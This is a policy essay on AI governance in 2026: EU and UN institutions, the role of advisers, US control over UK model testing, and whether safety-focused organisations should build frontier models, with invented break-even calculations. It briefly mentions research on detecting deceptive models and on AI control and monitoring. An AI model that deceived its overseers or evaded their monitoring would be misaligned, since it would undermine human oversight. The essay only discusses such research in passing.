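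The proposal did not change the dates for general models. The duties on their providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Commission investigations usually take far longer than four months to lead to a fine, so the serious test of these powers is probably still to come.

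Mistral's role complicates the idea that Europe needs its own champions to have a say. France's hopes for Mistral gave the French government a reason to resist rules for frontier models in 2023, and Mistral asked for a pause two years later. If Mistral had been as capable as OpenAI, Europe might have had more expertise to draw on, but its governments might also have wanted a weaker law.

Stricter enforcement would not remove some of the law's limits. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) points out in *The invisible side of AI governance* that the law does not cover military uses. In his reading, it also did not cover Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. Such a model could attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office would have no say over it. The Union's power comes from refusing to let companies sell in its market, so it has little hold over a company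 that isn't trying to sell there.

### What the United Nations has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may come from the same country. The same limit applies to a state with several of the world's leading AI companies and a state with none, which helps explain why the panel appeals to most UN member states and why the United States voted against the panel's membership.

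The panel's job is to summarise research every year in a form that is useful to governments, without telling them what to do. Governments planned to discuss its work in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor these meetings may deal with military AI or adopt binding rules. So far they have mainly given countries outside the G20 a place to be heard, though only at the agenda stage. That is still worth having, since more than a hundred states had no part in the earlier efforts that Chesterman counted.

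The UN panel also covers mostly the same subjects as Britain's report, led by Bengio, which began two years earlier. The British team has more experience, but the UN panel has a stronger claim to represent everyone. Governments can ignore the evidence from both.

### Advisers nobody has heard of

Segerie co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, a small organisation that builds no frontier models. He spends much of his time talking to the few officials in Paris and in international bodies who do the drafting. He writes that about 70 percent of the centre's work is private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker.

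He says an adviser who arrives with a list of demands may not get a second meeting, but one who helps an official with whatever she is working on that month may get a call later, when she has a question about catastrophic risk. The adviser can then suggest a sentence and point out that it carries no political risk, because another official document already says the same thing. This makes texts such as the Bletchley Declaration and Bengio's report useful to him, even though they are not binding.

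Segerie gives two examples. The G7 countries have a safety questionnaire for AI companies, whose answers are public, and his centre helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about when a risk becomes unreasonable. At UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, a working group was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI. The draft covered what people should not do with AI, but not what AI systems themselves should not do. The centre wrote a section on that, which the group included.

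Segerie also lists more than a dozen larger achievements that he credits to unnamed people working behind the scenes, including the AI Act's rules for general models and the Seoul commitments. He later added that his centre was not present for the vast majority of them, so the list shows that he believes in this kind of work but is not evidence that advisers caused the results. A more informative claim on the list is that the AI Office first planned to write the code of practice with industry alone, until someone persuaded it to include other groups.

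Segerie measures success partly by how often official documents repeat his centre's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators, reasonably objects that officials repeat what they already find acceptable, so an adviser who collects such quotations may be adapting to current politics without changing it. The same problem arises when a leading company asks for what would have happened anyway. The objection applies less to the UNESCO section than to most examples, because the draft had left the subject out.

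Public campaigns have attracted attention but have had trouble achieving more. Segerie also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which in September 2025 asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates. A month before the deadline, Burnham was still proposing that governments start work on something similar. Segerie thinks Mythos Preview and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did far more to alert officials than any open letter. If he is right, a frontier company influenced the agenda more than the campaigners did, though partly by frightening people.

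Some of the people who shape these rules later work for the companies the rules affect. Matt Clifford helped organise the Bletchley summit and wrote the plan that urged Britain to become an AI maker. In 2026 Anthropic gave him a global lobbying role while he still chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Non-leaders can build up expertise and contacts, but a rich company can hire the people who have them.

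### Washington's power to withhold the models

Nearly all of the work by Britain, the European Union and the United Nations on AI safety seems to depend on the United States. Britain can test a model only if an American company provides it, and Segerie calls the US position "the ultimate bottleneck" in several of the international forums where he has worked. He writes that much of his own strategy will have to wait if the US government refuses to engage until 2028.

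Events in September 2026 gave strong evidence for this view. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation that it was "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, one of two times in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from an American cybersecurity office and apparently had no legal force, but Anthropic seems to have complied. After three years of effort, Britain had no means of insisting on access.

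The White House reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on safety. Neither government has fully explained it. The institute may have been too useful to exclude, since American companies and agencies also want to know what the models can do. Within two months it was publishing unflattering results about two of OpenAI's best models, which it had tested with the safeguards off. A tester afraid of losing its access might have published less, though outsiders cannot know what the institute withheld.

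Other kinds of influence don't depend on early access. The institute can download Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone, and it has tested several. The United States can't take Inspect away from the evaluators who use it. American companies that want European customers have to obey the AI Act whether or not the White House approves. The United States could threaten tariffs to get the law changed, or stop its companies from selling their best models in Europe, as it briefly did with Anthropic's in June. But a lasting ban would cost those companies a great deal of money.

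A British frontier company would have given the institute one model that Washington could not withhold. But that model would not have helped the institute understand GPT-6 Astra, the sort of model Britain was worried about. The parliamentary committee wants a cheaper remedy, a legal power to examine models. Because Britain's market is smaller than the European Union's, a company might respond by launching its products in Britain late or not at all. Even so, a company could no longer simply refuse testing, as it could in September, without giving up British customers.

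## Whether a safety-focused organisation should build frontier models to gain influence

In 2021 seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.76 trillion. Its founders thought AI might be catastrophic but decided to build it anyway, partly to influence how others built it. Whether anyone else who shares that fear and can raise the money should do the same depends on how much influence they would gain and how much danger they would add.

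### The race to the top and the seat at the table

In his November essay, Amodei describes the race to the top as showing that careful practices are possible and letting competition push other companies to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy and risk analyses that help the public keep watch on the industry. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

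The recruiting story is believable, because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. Mowshowitz likes it too, but notes that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, leading a rival to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check how often this has worked.

The "seat at the table" argument is that regulators will take a large AI company more seriously than a campaigner or a small research group. A company that trains frontier models can tell a legislator what a proposed test would cost and whether it would work. If it already follows a rule, its rivals will find it harder to call the rule impossible. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous and mostly hostile essay, CA23 (2026) still calls commercial success "extremely useful for policy influence"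 and accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Influence is only worth having if the company asks for the right things. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have changed the company's mind, or the draft may have been an opening position for negotiation. But people who had counted on Anthropic to speak for them had no say in the draft or the later position.

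Amodei writes that a leading company "can pull others upward with more force", but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. This point deserves more attention than he gives it, because if a company near the frontier already has some of the influence, only the extra influence that comes with first place can justify the extra acceleration.

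### Why competition may not be enough

Steven Adler, who used to research safety at OpenAI, warned against relying on a race to the top in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025. He accepts that competition can make AI safer, because customers complain about an unreliable model and its developer hurries to fix it. But he argues that this pressure doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem, and his example is the 17 months that Meta took to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, it does not help much that most of the others are careful. Adler notes that Anthropic never claimed the race was sufficient, and he wants regulation to set a minimum standard for everyone.

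Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which make a model behave as intended. The argument has some merit, since few businesses will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions. But it weakens the case for a safety-focused company, because ordinary rivals would have done the profitable safety work without its example. The company would have to contribute unprofitable work, such as very expensive security or a long pause. Anthropic's rewritten safety framework makes much of this work conditional on what its rivals do.

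Mowshowitz objects instead that the "top" is too low. In his view, Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practice, and it draws its rivals into both races. The gains in safety don't justify the race to superintelligence if even the best safety practice is still inadequate. This view has some support inside the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A rival could therefore copy everything Anthropic does and still lack a plan.

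How much this influence matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks very small, and that one or two extra years spent on alignment would help a great deal. If he is right, good practice at a handful of companies could be nearly enough. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Someone who agrees with Lifland has much less reason to value Anthropic's influence, because the company is using it to ask for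 something other than a pause.

Some critics think Anthropic's founders did serious damage before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic published work on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Any laboratory that read it had reason to think that spending more would produce better models. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers that June, researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers for the resources to build large models of their own. Amodei had also helped to develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. He and his colleagues meant it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

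The critics guess that all this brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though nobody can check that. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, and somebody would eventually have tried making one much bigger. But managers at both Google and Meta resisted large investments until ChatGPT appeared, so such a product could otherwise have arrived much later. The history is a warning for anyone planning to build now, because the people involved also believed that getting ahead would give them time to make the technology safe.

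### Ways to gain influence without leading

A safety-focused organisation could build good models but deliberately stay a few months behind the leaders. Amodei's footnote implies that such a company would keep some of its influence over rivals. It would also set no capability records for them to beat, and it could test its safeguards on models strong enough to need them. But it would still put pressure on the leader, which might lose first place if it paused for three months.

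It is also a hard position to keep. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved away from it. Zarkesh worked there from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh believes the company and its leaders are sincere, but thinks their sincerity is part of the problem. People who are sure their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they can use that reason to excuse one compromise after another.

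Evaluators can gain influence without building frontier models. METR helped to invent safety frameworks and now has staff inside Anthropic, without having added a competitor to the AI race. Adler has taken a similar route by co-founding Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. But evaluators depend on the companies they test for access to models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes one expert as saying that because companies provide their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He blamed the same problem for short testing periods and limited access.

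A research group can also try to start a race to the top without building frontier models itself. Gleave (2025) argued in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that, now that several countries have frontier developers, people are only as safe as the least safe model. His organisation, FAR.AI, hopes to see safety techniques so effective that companies gain a competitive advantage by adopting them. Such techniques would spread even to developers who don't care about safety, but this approach can't work for precautions that will always cost money.

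Campaigning for binding law is the only one of these approaches that could reach a developer who doesn't want to be careful. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which voluntary commitments did not hold when they conflicted with releasing a model. Campaigners can also ask for things that a company with shareholders would find very awkward to propose. In July, for example, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But legislators can ignore campaigners, and the strictest American state bills so far have failed or lost their strictest parts. A frontier company can help a bill pass by supporting it, though it can also settle for a weaker one.

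A smaller country might want its own frontier model for better reasons than prestige. Its officials could call on engineers who had trained one, no foreign government could withdraw the model, and the country could study it at every stage of training without waiting for a company's permission. But few governments could keep spending on the scale required. Anthropic, which already had some of the best models in the world, raised $81.3 billion when it went public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A country that mainly wants expertise could train small models and adapt open-weight ones for far less, and unlike France, it would not have a national champion to protect.

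### How much safety research needs a frontier model

In 2023, Anthropic gave another reason for building frontier models, writing that safety researchers needed to work on them. If that is true, organisations without such models will fall behind on the evidence that regulators need and lose influence too.

A 2026 analysis used an AI model to score how far the main results of 521 safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, depended on access to the most capable models of the time. The model classified 477 of them. Only 13 of those, or 2.7 percent, needed a frontier model. Another 157 benefited from stronger models but could have established their main point without them. The other 307 used weaker models or none at all.

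Influential work depended more on capable models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3 percent needed a frontier model and about half benefited from stronger models. Frontier companies contributed to 36 percent of the papers whose origin was known, but to 52 percent of the highly cited ones. None of the 43 theory papers needed a frontier model. Methods for catching a deceptive model are hard to test on a model too weak to deceive, and research on controlling and monitoring AI had the greatest dependence, with 8.9 percent of papers needing a frontier model.

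The scores are rough. The analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five were each one step away on a four-step scale, and none involved the top score. Changing the AI model's instructions moved many papers between the middle categories but never put more than 5 percent of a sample in the top one. A more serious problem is that the collection leaves out unpublished research inside the companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest. Citations are also a poor measure of importance.

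Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a safety organisation must build frontier models to do useful research. When researchers do need a frontier model, they can buy access to most of them after release. Someone has to build models before others can study them, and many of the weaker ones in these papers had been close to the frontier a year or two earlier. But plenty of companies will build frontier models whether or not a safety-focused organisation does.

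### A break-even calculation

Supporters of building have to believe that the influence gained would reduce risk by more than the added competition would increase it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety rule would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and has a 30 percent chance of adoption. A safety-focused organisation expects that the influence it gains by building frontier models will raise that chance to 45 percent. The expected reduction in risk is 15 percent of 2 points, or 0.3 points. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry, and if that adds more than 0.3 points of risk, building increases the overall danger.

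In general, building frontier models is worthwhile when (*q* − *p*) × *r* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that a safety rule is adopted without the organisation's models, *q* is the chance with them, *r* is how much the rule reduces risk, and *c* is the risk added by competition. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Chance without building | Chance with building | Cut in risk if adopted | Most added risk that building can justify |
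|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 45% | 2 points | 0.3 points |
| The organisation has little influence | 30% | 33% | 2 points | 0.06 points |
| The rule would probably pass anyway | 80% | 85% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| The rule is much stronger | 30% | 45% | 5 points | 0.75 points |
| The organisation gets a weaker rule adopted | 30% | 45% | 2 points without building, 1.2 with | None (a loss of 0.06 points) |

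The last row is the most worrying for supporters of building. The organisation makes a rule much more likely, but officials adopt a milder rule that suits companies. Without the organisation, a 30 percent chance of a rule that cuts risk by 2 points gives an expected cut of 0.6 points. With it, a 45 percent chance of a 1.2-point cut gives 0.54. Building has therefore done slight harm, even before counting the added competition, and even though the organisation can point to a law it helped to pass.

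The same people and money could instead go to campaigning and testing. Suppose this would raise the chance of adoption from 30 to 38 percent. That is worth 0.16 points and adds no competitor. Building would have to beat that gain, so the most added risk it could justify falls from 0.3 points to 0.14.

The same method applies to Amodei's footnote. If a company close behind the leaders could raise the chance to 42 percent and the leader could raise it to 45 percent, being first adds only 3 percent of 2 points, or 0.06 points. A company could therefore be justified in building frontier models even if it shouldn't try to lead.

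### Entering the field and staying in it

A new company brings in investment, hires engineers to work on capabilities, and puts more competitive pressure on its rivals. When an established company leaves, most of these effects remain. Its engineers can join competitors, its methods are already widely known, and its customers will buy from someone else. So a company may add much more risk by entering than it removes by leaving.

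Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's entry adds 0.5 points of risk, leaving later would remove only 0.1, and its influence lowers risk by 0.3 points both at entry and later. The company should not have entered, because doing so raised risk overall, but it should now stay, because leaving would raise risk further. Anthropic's staff could therefore have good reasons to keep working there even if the critics of its founding are right. Those reasons would not justify a new group of worried researchers starting another company.

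A new safety-focused developer would probably gain less influence than Anthropic because Anthropic has already shown that a frontier developer can work under a safety framework. A second company might still help, for example by accepting a tougher rule than Anthropic will, but unless it knew in advance which rule that was, it would mostly be another competitor.

An established company could stay in the field without leading it, by slowing down and letting others build the most capable models, and still keep most of its expertise. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind. If a company will never make such a decision, choosing to enter the field also commits it to racing for as long as the race lasts, and its founders should consider that at the start.

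### How much time Anthropic's delays buy

A safety-focused company can also reduce risk directly by slowing down. Lifland and his colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the delay holds up only pretraining, while Anthropic's research continues.

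They expect more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the wait stayed in place while AI took over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months, if the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

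Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which is little time to solve a problem the company has no plan for yet.

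Suppose, to add one more invented number to these estimates, that each extra month of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points. The training delay would then cut it by 0.01 to 0.02 points, and a two-month delay by 0.4. A company whose influence cuts the risk by 0.3 points would cancel that gain by bringing dangerous AI forward by a month and a half. Critics of Anthropic's founders blame them for bringing it forward by years. Even if those critics exaggerate tenfold, the acceleration could easily outweigh a delay of a few days.

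The delay could still matter as an example if other companies followed it. If every frontier company waited six weeks, none would fall behind, and governments would have some evidence that slowing down was feasible. Lifland also thinks it is useful for Anthropic to practise a waiting period.

### How revenue changes what a company wants

The calculation so far assumes that the organisation will still want the rule when it has the influence to get it. Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, doubted that organisations keep to their good intentions under competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in a *Scoop* interview.

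Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to resist such pressure. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can override the company on safety matters, including by delaying or stopping a release. Tangermann also reports doubts about the trust. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee doubted that the trust had any meaningful power. The law professor Ann Lipton said the trust and the founders hold the power together, so people either trust them to balance society's interests or they don't.

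Nolan (2026), however, reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That is an expensive decision for a newly public company. Investors apparently did not object much, since its shares rose about 7 percent after it announced the training delay, though a price can move for many reasons on a single morning. Investors may also have agreed with Lifland that the delay would change very little.

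The expected gain from building is much smaller if the organisation's aims might change. In the starting example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it still wants the rule when the time comes. Those cases contribute 0.18 points. Suppose also that in the other 40 percent of cases it uses its influence against the rule and cuts the chance of adoption from 30 percent to 20. Those cases subtract 0.08 points, so the gain falls from 0.3 points to 0.1. Campaigners and evaluators can change their minds too, especially if they depend on a company's money or access, but they have less to lose from a strict rule.

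### Benefits other than influence

A safety-focused company may do good even if no rival or official listens to it. Its customers use its models instead of someone else's, and CA23 considers Anthropic's models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. It can also look for dangers in models that outsiders haven't seen, as Anthropic did when it found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He also expects it to cure diseases, which would be a benefit apart from safety.

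These benefits belong in the calculation. If they cut the risk by another 0.2 points, building in the starting example can be justified even if it adds as much as 0.5 points of danger. But the benefits count only to the extent that they wouldn't have happened otherwise. Because OpenAI found the same cryptographic weaknesses anyway, Anthropic's contribution is much smaller than its discovery suggests. A developer that builds mainly for these benefits should say so, because they don't depend on influencing anyone else's safety rules.

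Building frontier models can also produce money for the alternatives, such as safety research, testing and campaigns for stricter laws. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the stock market listing made billionaires and multimillionaires of many employees sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its followers consider AI one of the most neglected dangers, so some of this wealth may go to such work. That could considerably help groups that have always had far less money than the companies, but some of them would then be judging a company whose shares fund their work.
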